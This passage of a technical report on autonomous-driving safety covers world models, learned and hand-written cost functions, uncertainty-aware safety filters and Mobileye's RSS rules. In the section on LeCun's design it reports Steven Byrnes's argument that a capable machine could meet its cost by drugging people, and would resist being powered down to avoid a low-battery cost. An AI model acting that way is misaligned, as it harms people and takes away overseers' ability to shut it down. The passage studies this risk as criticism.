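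Unlabelled data still helped when labels were available. Goldshmidt and colleagues trained two versions of a small network to predict collisions. One started from random numbers, and the other had first learned from 2.25 million unlabelled dashcam videos by filling in hidden parts, as V-JEPA does. On their test of unusual situations, the first had an average precision of 0.693 and the second 0.974, where 1 is a perfect score. This is the best evidence here that watching ordinary traffic helps a machine learn what is dangerous. However, the experiment doesn't show that unlabelled video works better than other kinds of preparation, and both versions still needed people to mark the accidents.

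The full-sized system raised the alarm before 91.3 percent of events. These alarms came an average of 1.31 seconds ahead. A car travelling at 14 metres per second covers about 18 metres in that time, and could stop in 14 metres if it immediately braked at 7 metres per second squared. False alarms are the harder problem. On another test, the system gave a false alarm for 4.6 percent of the clips without a collision. If ordinary driving resembled those clips and the system checked the road every 10 seconds, it would raise about 17 false alarms an hour.

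BADAS-2.0 also rates situations rather than actions. It estimates whether a collision is coming given how people usually drive, so it can't compare the outcomes of braking and swerving. An engineer could pair it with a world model that takes actions as input, and use it to score the future predicted for each action. It would then have to work on predicted representations as well as real video, which Goldshmidt and colleagues did not test.

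A simulator can crash a car in thousands of ways and label each crash automatically, because it already tracks which objects touch. People still have to decide which accidents to include and how the simulated pedestrians behave. Gandhi and colleagues chose real crashes because they thought skills learned in simulation carried over well only to simple places, such as empty corridors, though simulators have improved a great deal since 2017. A learned world model can also generate accidents, but if it was trained on very few crashes, the ones it generates may be wrong, and a cost function learned from them would then be wrong too.

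Language models offer a way to judge dangers that nobody has filmed, because they have learned from huge amounts of writing about accidents. An engineer could give one a picture or a description of an imagined future and ask how dangerous it is. This needs no new labels, but it relies on judgements people have already written down. So far the results are mixed. In Goldshmidt and colleagues' tests, a version of Nvidia's Cosmos with 2 billion parameters scored 0.941 for predicting collisions after training on Nexar's labels. Nexar's smallest model, with 22 million parameters, scored 0.984. However, Nexar ran the comparison on its own clips, and a specialised model the size of that Cosmos version is a poor guide to how the largest language models would perform.

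Recommending what to do was harder. Another language model, with about 4 billion parameters, gave exactly the same short instruction as the human annotators 12.2 percent of the time. This rose to 43.6 percent after further training on thousands of descriptions written by people. Those figures probably understate how well the model did, because the test marked "slow down" as wrong if the annotator had written "brake".

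### A cost that designers write

LeCun's design needs no recorded accidents in principle. Meta AI divides its cost module into an *intrinsic cost*, which designers write and the machine can never change, and a *critic*, which is trained. The intrinsic cost rates how bad a state is at that moment, for instance because the machine is damaged or has broken a built-in rule. The critic predicts how much intrinsic cost will follow later. LeCun (2022) compares it in lecture slides to the critic in reinforcement learning. The total is

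$$C(s) = \sum_i IC_i(s) + \sum_j TC_j(s)$$

where each $IC_i$ is a fixed term and each $TC_j$ is a trainable one.

When a car's front wheels go over the edge of a cliff, the car is still undamaged, so the intrinsic cost may be low. The critic is supposed to add a high cost for the damage that follows. It could learn to do this without a real fall if the world model predicted one and the intrinsic cost module scored the predicted wreck. But a force sensor can't measure a predicted impact, which is only a list of numbers, so the system also needs a way to convert those numbers into an estimate of force or damage. BADGR learned this kind of conversion from real collisions.

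Harm to other people is harder still, because the car has no sensor for it. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) that LeCun's paper never spells out how to build the intrinsic cost. He quotes every passage describing it, and these passages mention force overloads, extreme heat and low batteries, along with curiosity, enjoying human company and finding human pain unpleasant. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, which is more sympathetic to the design, also notes that LeCun wants cost terms for "safety guardrails" but does not say what they are.

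Byrnes guesses how designers might write the social terms. People would watch video from the robot and score each moment on questions such as whether someone nearby is in pain. A network would learn to predict the scores, and the designers would freeze it and add it to the intrinsic cost. This would bring human labelling back into the part of the system that defines what counts as harm.

He argues that a capable machine could satisfy such a cost in ways nobody wanted. In his most extreme example, it straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin, so that they are cheerful, feel no pain and praise it. He also thinks the selfish terms would cause trouble, because a machine that gets a high cost for a low battery has a reason to stop people from cutting off its power. These arguments are about machines that can make elaborate plans in the wider world, rather than a delivery van that can only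 steer, brake and accelerate.

He also argues that a planner searching for actions with a low predicted cost tends to choose ones whose cost it has underestimated, and this applies to the van too. Suppose the planner compares 100 plans that are all equally dangerous, with a true cost of 10, and its estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 2. It will choose the plan with the lowest estimate, which will typically be about 5. The more plans it considers, the more it will underestimate the danger of the one it picks. If the cost for hitting people depends on a detector that often misses wheelchair users, the planner may rate a path through a wheelchair user as the best one.

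In the comments on his post, Byrnes raises a more practical problem. The fixed cost takes a representation as its input, and the representation changes as the machine keeps learning. A number that used to mean "person ahead" might later mean something else. Engineers could freeze the encoder, as Assran and colleagues did, but the machine's perception would then stop improving. They could also retrain the cost after every change, but then it would no longer be immutable.

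*Safety Implications* gives one reason to prefer LeCun's design anyway. The machine plans explicitly, so people could check each plan for catastrophic states before it acts. That would be an advantage over a network that turns camera images directly into steering commands, provided someone can work out what the predicted representations mean. Commenters on both posts doubt that interpreting them will be easy.

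### Not hitting people, and caring about them

*Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024) presents LeCun's approach as a way to build systems that are "steerable and safe". According to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital for keeping AI under human control*, he explained in a LinkedIn post responding to Hinton that he would do this by hardwiring AI systems so that they can act only to complete the objectives people give them, subject to guardrails. He considers submission to humans and empathy the two most important guardrails, but says many simple, low-level ones would also be needed, such as not running people over.

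This answers part of the criticism, because a rule against running people over is narrow enough to write down. For instance, the penalty could be zero unless the model predicts that the car will hit a person, and otherwise proportional to the car's kinetic energy at impact. Engineers could test the rule against recorded near misses. They would still need labelled examples to check that the model recognises people reliably, but they wouldn't have to settle what makes a human life go well. Empathy and submission have no comparable formula, and on these LeCun's reply mostly restates the aim that Byrnes says nobody knows how to achieve.

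Narrow penalties can also go wrong. A car penalised only for hitting pedestrians can avoid the penalty by staying parked, so designers have to add a penalty for delay and decide how much delay a small risk to a pedestrian is worth. The car can also avoid the penalty by swerving away from a pedestrian and into the path of a lorry. Designers can fix such problems by adding more penalties, but only once they have anticipated the problems or seen them happen.

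LeCun expects built-in guardrails to make AI systems safe by construction, according to *Steering the future of AI*, Digital Watch's summary of one of his talks. He compares this with how careful engineering and regulation made aircraft safe. The comparison is reasonable, but aviation also owes much of its safety to investigators who worked out why aeroplanes had crashed. If guardrails for cars also improve through crash investigations, a car may avoid a type of accident it has never had because other cars have had it.

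## How does an expectation become a cautious action?

Predicting an outcome and estimating how bad it would be make a machine safer only if they change how it moves. A car can use these estimates to slow down before anything goes wrong. It can also pass each planned action through a *safety filter*, which checks the action and replaces it if it would lead to a failure.

### Choosing a speed

Suppose a pedestrian has walked behind a parked van and may step out 12 metres ahead of a car. The car needs half a second to detect her and apply the brakes, and then slows at 7 metres per second squared. At a speed of $v$ metres per second, it covers $0.5v$ metres during the delay and $v^2/14$ metres while braking. The highest speed at which it can stop in time is the solution of

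$$0.5v + \frac{v^2}{14} = 12$$

which is about 9.9 metres per second, or 36 km/h. At 50 km/h, the car would cover nearly 7 of the 12 metres before the brakes acted, and would still be doing about 40 km/h when it reached her. On a wet road where it could slow at only 4 metres per second squared, it would have to approach at 29 km/h.

A planner can arrive at the lower speed by weighing the risk of a collision against the delay from slowing down. Suppose the designers treat hitting someone at 40 km/h as equivalent to 100,000 seconds of delay (an arbitrary figure). Driving the last 30 metres at 36 km/h instead of 50 takes about 0.9 seconds longer. If the model predicts a 1 percent chance that the pedestrian steps out at the wrong moment, staying at 50 km/h is as bad, on average, as a delay of 1,000 seconds, so the planner slows down. With these figures, it would slow down for any chance above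 about 1 in 110,000.

If the model has lost track of the pedestrian, every rollout shows an empty road. The estimated probability of a collision is then zero and slowing down only adds delay, so the planner keeps the car at 50 km/h. A harsher penalty for hitting people would make no difference, because the planner would multiply it by zero. In Xie and Alanwar's main test, V-JEPA 2 lost track of a hidden moving ball within about 0.3 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about 4 metres in that time, so a model with the same fault would have lost track of the pedestrian well before the car reached the van.

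Even if the model keeps track of a person it can no longer see, it may assign only a 2 percent chance to each of 50 places where she could be. If she could step into the road from five of those places, there is a 10 percent chance that she is in one of them. A planner that ignored any place below 5 percent would drive on as if nobody were there.

Slowing to 36 km/h doesn't cover every case either, because she might step out when the car is closer. The car would have to be doing about 20 km/h to stop within 5 metres, and about 10 km/h to stop within 2 metres. Leaving a 2-metre gap beside the van helps more than driving past it very slowly. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second would need 1.4 seconds to cross the gap. A car at 36 km/h covers 14 metres in that time so, ignoring its length, it would either have room to stop or have already passed her. A child running at 3 metres per second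 would cross the gap in 0.7 seconds, and the car could still hit her if she appeared when it was between about 7 and 12 metres away. The safe speed therefore depends on who might be behind the van as well as on whether anyone is. Engineers can write such speed rules by hand, but the rules still need an estimate of where people might be.

### Slowing down when unsure

A network can output a very low chance of a collision in a place unlike anything in its training data. One way to detect such cases is to train an *ensemble*, a group of networks that start from different random numbers and learn from slightly different samples of the same recordings. The networks learn much the same thing about situations with plenty of examples in the recordings, but where examples are few, their outputs tend to differ because they depend on each network's starting numbers and sample. Engineers use the size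 of these differences to measure *epistemic uncertainty*, the uncertainty that comes from too little relevant training data.

Chance in the world does not make the predictions of well-trained networks differ. If cyclists turn left at a junction half the time, every such network will give a left turn a 50 percent probability, even though nobody can tell which way the next cyclist will go.

Three years before BADGR, Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, used disagreement to slow down small robots. Each network in their ensemble took a camera picture and a planned series of movements, and predicted whether the robot would hit something. The program then combined the networks into a deliberately pessimistic estimate:

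$$\tilde{P} = L\big(\text{mean}(f) + \lambda \cdot \text{sd}(f)\big), \qquad L(y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-y}}$$

$f$ is a network's raw output, sd is the standard deviation across the ensemble, $\lambda$ sets how much disagreement counts, and $L$ turns the result into a probability. Suppose the average output is −4, which by itself means a 1.8 percent chance of a collision, and $\lambda$ is 1. A standard deviation of 0.2 raises the estimate to only 2.2 percent, while a standard deviation of 3 raises it to 27 percent. The program measures disagreement in the raw outputs because $L$ would shrink much of it. For example, outputs of −5 and −10 both correspond to a chance below 1 percent.

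The cost of a collision grew with the square of the robot's speed, so a higher estimate made slower movements cheaper. In a simplified version, suppose the robot also pays a cost equal to the square of the gap between its speed and a target of 1.2 metres per second. If the collision cost is 10 times the speed squared, and the estimate doesn't depend on speed, the best speed is

$$v = \frac{1.2}{1 + 10\tilde{P}}$$

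This gives about 1.0 metre per second in the familiar place and 0.3 in the unfamiliar one. The robots still learned by bumping into things, but the low speed kept the early bumps gentle.

A robot could also have fewer fast crashes because it is slower everywhere. Kahn and colleagues checked for this with a simulated drone by replacing the ensemble's disagreement with a constant. Constants of up to 10 made training no safer. A constant of 100 made it safer but left the drone much worse at its task. The ensemble did better than either, so its disagreement must have contained some information about the drone's surroundings.

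The results on real robots were modest. A one-tenth-scale radio-controlled car had 13 percent fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second when it took the ensemble's disagreement into account, and ended up driving about as fast. By the end of training, it avoided a collision in almost 70 percent of runs either way. The 13 percent is weak evidence, because the researchers ran each version only twice, for about 15 minutes of driving each time. A real drone also crashed less but didn't get as close to its target speed. The researchers suggested that the drone's uncertainty estimates may have been too pessimistic, which would leave a robot "perpetually scared".

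Disagreement between the networks would probably not help with the pedestrian behind the van. Traffic recordings contain many parked vans, so the networks may all predict a clear road. The car would slow down for a carnival float, which is easy to avoid, and drive normally past the van.

### Refusing an action

Some failures depend more on how a robot moves than on how cautious it is in general. If a robot arm lifts an open bag of sweets by the closed end, the sweets fall out. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a safety filter for failures like this, which are easy to recognise in a picture but hard to describe in equations.

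Their *latent safety filter* starts with a world model trained on recordings of a robot's actions and what its cameras captured. A second network, the failure classifier, learns from pictures that people have marked as safe or failed. It gives each representation $z$ a number $\ell(z)$, which is negative if the failure has already happened. The classifier can't prevent anything by itself, because it responds only once the sweets are on the table. The filter therefore needs a third quantity, the value $V(z)$:

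$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V\big(f(z,a)\big)\Big\}$$

Here $f(z,a)$ is the world model's prediction of what follows action $a$. The max corresponds to the robot taking the best available action from then on, and the min keeps the worst moment along the way. $V$ is negative if the robot has already failed or can no longer avoid failing. Taking the minimum, rather than adding up scores over time, prevents many good moments from making up for one disaster.

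A robot on a track of five cells, numbered 0 to 4, shows how this works. There is a drop at cell 4. A moving robot can drive on, which takes it one cell further and keeps it moving, or brake, which also carries it one cell further but then stops it. Let $\ell$ be −1 at the drop and 1 everywhere else. A robot that has stopped before the drop is safe and has a value of 1. The other values follow by working backwards from cell 4:

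| Moving robot at cell | $\ell$ | Value after driving on | Value after braking | $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1 | – | – | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At cell 3 the robot hasn't failed yet, so $\ell$ is still 1. But both actions take it over the drop, so $V$ is −1. At cell 2 the robot can still avoid the drop by braking. If its planner proposes driving on from there, the filter calculates that $V$ would be −1 at cell 3 and brakes instead. A simpler filter that checked only whether the next cell was a failure would let the robot drive on to cell 3, where braking no longer works.

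A table like this is impossible for camera pictures. In the experiment with the bag, each representation contained about 98,000 numbers, so another network learned to estimate $V$. It learned by trial and error inside the world model, where a spill does no damage. The same training produced a backup policy, a program that picks actions to keep $V$ as high as possible. When the robot is working, the filter predicts the result of each proposed action and allows it if the predicted value is above a small margin. Otherwise the backup policy takes over.

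### How well the filter worked

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car that had to avoid an obstacle, where they could calculate the right answers exactly. They ran it from 250 starting positions in which a collision was avoidable. Using camera pictures and the car's heading, the filter avoided a collision in 240 of them. A version with direct access to the car's true position avoided a collision in 246.

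The next test used a simulated arm that had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. Without the filter, the arm knocked one over in 36 percent of 50 runs, even though its training had included a penalty for doing so. With the filter, this fell to 20 percent. The arm completed the task safely in all other runs, with and without the filter. In one recorded failure, the value turned negative at the 14th step, as the red blocks began to tip. The classifier detected the failure at the 28th step, when the blocks had already fallen.

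For the real bag, the world model learned from 1,300 recordings. The arm moved at random in 1,000, lifted the bag without spilling in 150, and spilled the sweets in the other 150. The researchers marked the spills by hand. They also trained a separate policy to lift the bag badly, by having it copy people who picked up bags by the closed end. They had sealed those bags, so the policy never learned that lifting an open bag this way spills the sweets.

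The badly trained policy spilled in 73 percent of 15 runs without the filter and in 26 percent with it. Three of the four spills with the filter were of a single sweet. A well-trained policy spilled one sweet in 15 runs, with or without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it. The filter also worked when a person steered the arm, stopping sharp pulls on the closed end and slowing sideways movements.

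Fifteen runs is a small sample, but the difference is large. This is the closest example here to what LeCun proposes, because the robot rejected actions based on what a learned model predicted they would do. But the training recordings included 150 spills, and Nakamura and colleagues say that the filter can protect only against outcomes the world model can predict, so the model needs some unsafe data. Spilling sweets 150 times does little harm, but a car would need its examples of serious failures from a simulator or from other people's accidents.

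Exact values of $V$ would guarantee only that the robot avoids every avoidable failure within its world model. On the track, if the model placed the drop at cell 5 when it was really at cell 4, a correct calculation would rate cell 3 as safe, and the robot would go over the drop. In practice the values are not exact either. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their working system has no formal guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and the estimate of $V$ may all contain errors.

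### Unfamiliar states

The filter still prevented spills when the researchers changed the colour of the bag or covered the table with a black cloth. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer and more papery. The encoder, a ready-made network called DINOv2, probably represented the two brands of bag similarly. But the world model had learned only how a Skittles bag bends, so its predictions were wrong.

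A world model can also predict that a dangerous action is safe because its training data never showed the danger. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe a model trained on recordings of a simulated car that never showed it entering a certain dangerous area. When the model had to predict what would happen if the car drove in, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. A safety filter that relied on this prediction would let the car go ahead.

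Their remedy, UNISafe, treats unfamiliar predictions as failures. An ensemble of small networks learns to predict the next representation, and the program measures how much they disagree:

$$u = H\Big(\text{average of the predictions}\Big) - \text{average of } H\Big(\text{each prediction}\Big)$$

$H$ measures how spread out a predicted distribution is. If five networks all predict that a block will fall left or right with equal chance, both terms are the same and $u$ is zero. If some are sure it will fall left and the others are sure it will fall right, each prediction is narrow but their average is wide, so $u$ is high. The subtraction is there to remove chance and leave only epistemic uncertainty. UNISafe then replaces $\ell(z)$ with

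$$\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\}$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The result is negative if the robot has failed or if $u$ is above a threshold $\epsilon$. Because this number goes into the same equation for $V$, the filter learns to turn back before the robot reaches a state from which it can't avoid the unfamiliar.

Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe in simulation on an arm that had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three. These are the results from 1,000 starting positions, as percentages:

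| Filter | Failed | Succeeded safely | Ran out of time | Filter active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 58 | 1 | 0 |
| Nakamura's filter | 30 | 68 | 1 | 7 |
| UNISafe | 20 | 72 | 8 | 38 |
| UNISafe, using total uncertainty | 18 | 54 | 28 | 51 |

The last row shows a version of UNISafe that did not separate epistemic uncertainty from chance. It failed slightly less often, but it interfered so much that the arm completed fewer tasks safely than with no filter. The full UNISafe made a reasonable trade-off, though it intervened about five times as often as Nakamura's filter.

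Using a real robot arm, the researchers replayed 50 recorded sequences of movements that had made a Jenga tower collapse. The tower still fell in 82 percent of replays with Nakamura's filter and in 8 percent with UNISafe. This is strong evidence that UNISafe can interrupt known mistakes. The replays did not test whether the arm could then finish the game, and the blocks always started in roughly the same arrangement.

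UNISafe has a statistical guarantee that limits false alarms in familiar situations. To set the threshold $\epsilon$ for Jenga, the researchers kept 30 recordings out of training. For each one, a program found the level that $u$ stayed below for 90 percent of the time. It then took the 28th smallest of these 30 levels as $\epsilon$. This method, called *conformal calibration*, guarantees that a new recording of the same kind has at least a 90 percent chance of staying below the threshold for at least 90 percent of its length. The guarantee doesn't limit how often UNISafe misclassifies an unfamiliar danger as familiar, and Seo and colleagues don't claim that the whole system is guaranteed to be safe.

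They also added a rule that the robot stops and waits for a person if even the backup action leads somewhere unfamiliar. In one test, the arm carried on when the target block was a different colour, but it halted when the scene looked very different from its training recordings.

### When the networks agree and are wrong

UNISafe relies on the networks in its ensemble disagreeing when the world model is wrong, but sometimes they agree. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) simulated a car entering a slippery area where it moved one and a half times as fast as in training. The pictures looked normal and the networks had all learned the car's usual speed, so their disagreement stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

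The car's own observations did reveal the problem, because it kept ending up further along than the model had predicted. Cao and Bansal built a filter that measures this error at every step:

$$e_t = \lVert z_t - \hat{z}_t \rVert_2$$

Here $\hat{z}_t$ is the predicted representation and $z_t$ is the one the encoder produces from the new picture. This is a measure of surprise, much like the one researchers use to test V-JEPA. The filter uses recent errors to set a radius $q$, and judges the next action by the worst value within that distance of the prediction:

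$$\bar{V} = \min_{\lVert z - \hat{z}_{t+1} \rVert_2 \le q} V(z)$$

On the five-cell track, suppose recent predictions have been wrong by up to one cell. A robot moving at cell 1 is about to drive on to cell 2, which normally has a value of 1. With an error of one cell, it might end up moving at cell 3 instead, where the value is −1. The filter therefore brakes at cell 1, one cell earlier than before. If the prediction was right, the robot stops at cell 2, earlier than it needed to.

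The filter adjusts the radius as the robot works. The target is for the error to exceed the radius in 20 percent of steps. A setting controls the radius, and lowering it makes the next radius larger. The program lowers this setting by 0.04 each time the error exceeds the radius, and raises it by 0.01 each time the error stays inside. These changes cancel out when the error exceeds the radius in one step out of five, which is the 20 percent target. The radius also has an upper limit, so that the filter doesn't react to physically impossible scenes.

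In the slippery area, the error rose sharply, the radius grew, and the filter steered the car away in time. Cao and Bansal also ran 480 tests on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When they fed the world model camera pictures that were 10 steps old, about two thirds of a second, their filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the best other filter. In a simulated task where an arm had to avoid knocking over a vase, UNISafe had the fewest failures after the researchers introduced similar faults, but it often avoided failure by stalling, because it kept classing the situation as unfamiliar. Cao and Bansal's filter completed the task more often.

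Their guarantee covers how often the error exceeds the radius, but is weak at the settings they used on the real arm. For a run of 100 steps, or about seven seconds, it gives at least a 75 percent chance that the error exceeds the radius in no more than 62 percent of steps. The evidence for the filter is therefore the number of failures it prevented in the tests, not this guarantee. Cao and Bansal say that their method offers no formal guarantee of safety.

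They also describe the method as reactive, since the filter can respond only after an error appears. This works well on an icy road, where the first slight skid gives a warning before the next bend, but much less well with the parked van, because a model that has lost track of the pedestrian makes no unusual error until she steps out.

### When safe and unsafe scenes look the same

A filter can use only the information the encoder has kept. If an action is safe in one scene and dangerous in another, but the encoder gives both scenes the same representation, the filter must treat them alike, so it either allows the dangerous action or refuses the safe one. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) presents a way to measure how many needless refusals this causes.

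A cell is a group of similar representations and actions. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions that fall into a cell with at least one dangerous action. Suppose one cell contains 50 safe actions, a second contains 40 safe and one dangerous, and a third contains 10 safe and nine dangerous. The second and third cells hold 50 of the 100 safe actions, so the overlap is 50 percent. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse all 50 to block every dangerous action. A filter that distinguishes actions within a cell can refuse fewer safe actions, but no filter can distinguish scenes with identical representations.

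Mootz and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal and a block may be in the way. The block appears in the camera pictures but not in the measurements of the ball's position and speed. Their world model came from a 2026 paper that LeCun co-wrote, and learns by predicting representations. They compared filters based on the world model's own representation, on one trained to predict safety labels as well, and on a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. They calibrated all three to accept about 2 percent of dangerous actions:

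| | World model alone | World model trained with safety labels | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Dangerous actions accepted, if the block is the danger | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

With no filter, the planner also reached 72 percent of goals, but 48 percent of all its runs ended with the ball touching a wall or the block, compared with 7 percent with the separate encoder.

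The world model's representation kept almost no information about the block. The test used 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block was, so that the same push was safe in one and dangerous in the other. The filter based on the world model alone gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair. LeCun's plan lets the encoder drop details that don't help with prediction, such as leaves, but the encoder may also drop an obstacle, as it did here.

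The world-model filter met the 2 percent guarantee overall but accepted 15 percent of the pushes that were dangerous because of the block. The guarantee covers dangerous actions of all kinds, and most of them involved walls, which the filter could avoid by using the ball's position. In the same way, a car's filter could meet a target for all collisions while failing to detect most wheelchair users.

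In the most effective remedy, Mootz and colleagues kept the self-supervised world model for planning but gave the filter its own encoder, trained on examples labelled safe or dangerous. This division is practical, but it means the unlabelled data contributed little to the filter's safety. Their test covers only one simple maze with a block that never moves during a run, and other world models may retain more of the information the filter needs.

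### The cost of too much caution

Refusing safe actions is dangerous on a road. Suppose two cars are travelling at 50 km/h, 15 metres apart, and the front car's filter brakes unnecessarily at 7 metres per second squared. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes just as hard, she will hit the stopped car at about 33 km/h. If the front car had instead eased down to 36 km/h and she had slowed in the same way after the same delay, the gap would have shrunk by only about 6 metres.

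A car that shows caution by adjusting its speed is therefore easier on other drivers than one that waits until the last moment to act. Nakamura's filter is designed to leave the robot alone for as long as it can and then steer away from danger as strongly as possible, which the researchers list as a limitation. A version for cars could use a larger safety margin and brake more gently, but it would interrupt safe driving more often.

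Even the best filter in the maze refused 16 percent of safe actions. A car that checked one action a second and refused safe ones at that rate would brake unnecessarily about 580 times an hour. This figure overstates the problem, because the maze actions were random pushes in a tight space, and a sensible driving plan would come close to danger less often. But a usable filter for a car would have to raise false alarms thousands of times less often.

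Stopping is also a poorer fallback for a car than for a robot arm. Cao and Bansal argue that an unfinished task is less serious than a failure, because the robot stays intact and can carry on. That is true of an arm beside a vase, but a car that stops in a narrow street may block an ambulance, and one that stops on a level crossing may be hit by a train. Designers could count "stopped on the tracks" as a failure when they train the classifier. The value would then be negative for any car that could no longer clear the tracks, and the filter would stop it before the crossing instead of on it. Designers would have to do the same for junctions, tunnels and fire-station exits, and the filter would need to recognise each of them.

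Slowing down can block a road too. A car that drove past 300 metres of parked vehicles at 10 km/h, so that it could stop for anyone who stepped out 2 metres ahead, would take 108 seconds instead of 22. Drivers stuck behind it might overtake where they shouldn't and put people between the parked cars at greater risk.

False alarms can also lead designers to weaken a safeguard, as Uber did with its one-second delay before emergency braking.

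## Could engineers write these expectations in instead?

A written rule can make a car slow down at a blind corner even if no model has learned that people come round corners. A program can also keep a list of objects and continue tracking them while a van hides them, and people can supply names and warnings through labels and text. Engineers can prove things about written rules, which designers couldn't do for their working learned safety filters. But the proofs depend on assumptions, and some of those about hidden people favour the car.

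### A formula for following distance

The best-known written rules are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed them as a way to turn the legal duty to take reasonable care into mathematics. A car following RSS must not hit anyone from behind or cut in recklessly. It must brake for a car stuck in a junction even if its own light is green, and be careful where it can't see far. It must also avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another.

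The rule about hitting someone from behind comes with a formula. It assumes that the front car suddenly brakes hard while the rear car speeds up for a moment before reacting. The gap between them must be at least

$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

or zero if this is negative. Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the rear car's response time, and $a$ is the most it might accelerate during that time. The rear car promises to brake by at least $b_{\min}$ and assumes that the front car will brake by no more than $b_{\max}$. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

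Suppose both cars are travelling at 14 metres per second, the response time is half a second, and $a = 2$, $b_{\min} = 4$ and $b_{\max} = 8$ metres per second squared. The rear car then needs a gap of about 23 metres. If the gap becomes too short, the rear car has to brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder once the response time is over. A car that starts with a safe gap and always responds this way can't hit the car in front, because it still has just enough room to stop when the gap becomes unsafe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend this proof to sideways movement, junctions and pedestrians, and show that nobody would collide if all road users followed the rules.

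The proof doesn't cover a front car that brakes harder than $b_{\max}$. With $b_{\max}$ set to 6, the required gap falls to 19 metres, and the rear car might hit a front car that braked at 8. With no limit on $b_{\max}$, the gap has to allow for a front car that stops instantly, so it grows to 35 metres. Drivers in city traffic would probably keep pulling into a gap that long. The researchers want regulators to choose these values because they determine how much danger a car may ignore.

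### What RSS lets a car assume about hidden people

If a car assumed the worst about every place it can't see, it could never join some roads. A car that takes three seconds to pull out from behind a building needs 46 metres of clear road if hidden cars travel at up to 15.4 metres per second, and 150 metres if they travel at up to 50. If there is no limit on their speed, no stretch of road is long enough. RSS therefore lets the car assume that hidden vehicles stay within a speed range, which may depend on the place and on who has priority.

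Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat a child behind a parked car in the same way, and write that "the car can assume that the occluded pedestrian will not perform a cut-in". The car needn't plan for the child to step out in front of it, though it must respond once the child is visible. The Waymo taxi in Santa Monica might have complied with RSS by passing the double-parked SUV at 17 mph and braking as soon as the girl appeared. A regulator could require cars near schools to assume that a hidden child may run out at 3 metres per second. But somebody would have to decide where and when that assumption applies, which is much of what a learned model of the street is meant to infer.

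RSS guarantees only that a car will not be to blame for a crash, so people can still get hurt. Suppose a car is following a van on a motorway, and the van swerves at the last moment around a stopped lorry. The car may hit the lorry, because RSS lets it follow as though the van were keeping a safe distance from whatever is ahead. RSS allows this because leaving room for a hidden stopped vehicle would take about 45 metres at 30 metres per second, which is more than drivers usually leave. The van broke the rules but wasn't in the collision, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that nobody may be clearly responsible.

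The rules also need correct inputs. The researchers calculate that a car has to stay about 50 centimetres away from a pedestrian standing in a residential street. In Tempe, Uber's software usually treated the woman as standing still, so an RSS check given the same information would have let the car continue until quite late.

### Assuming a vehicle behind every obstruction

Other engineers plan for hidden road users more strictly. Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018), in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, describe a planner that works like this:

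1. A program finds the edges of the area the sensors can see. It keeps those where a lane with right of way leads into the car's path.
2. At each of these edges, it assumes that there is a vehicle just out of sight, travelling at anything from zero to 110 percent of the speed limit.
3. It calculates everywhere that vehicle could be at each moment of the next 2.25 seconds if it follows its lane and doesn't accelerate by more than 10 metres per second squared.
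4. The planner proposes a tenth of a second of normal driving, followed by braking to a stop. If this path stays clear of all the places a hidden vehicle could be, the car drives the first tenth of a second. If not, the planner tries slower versions. If none of them works, the car carries out the braking plan that passed the check one step earlier.

The car therefore always has an escape plan that it has already checked. When the car is crossing or joining other traffic, stopping may be dangerous, so the plan has to end in a safe gap. The guarantee depends on an accurate map, sensors that detect every visible obstacle, and drivers hidden from view not exceeding the speed limit by more than 10 percent.

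The researchers tested the worst-case planner in simulation, with perfect sensors. In one test, a car approached a T-junction at 9 metres per second while a container hid the main road. A planner that ignored hidden vehicles detected an oncoming car after 2.1 seconds and braked as hard as possible, but it could avoid a crash only if the other driver reacted. The worst-case planner slowed to about 2.4 metres per second, and by then it could see far enough to decide whether to stop or go. It also got through two other junctions safely.

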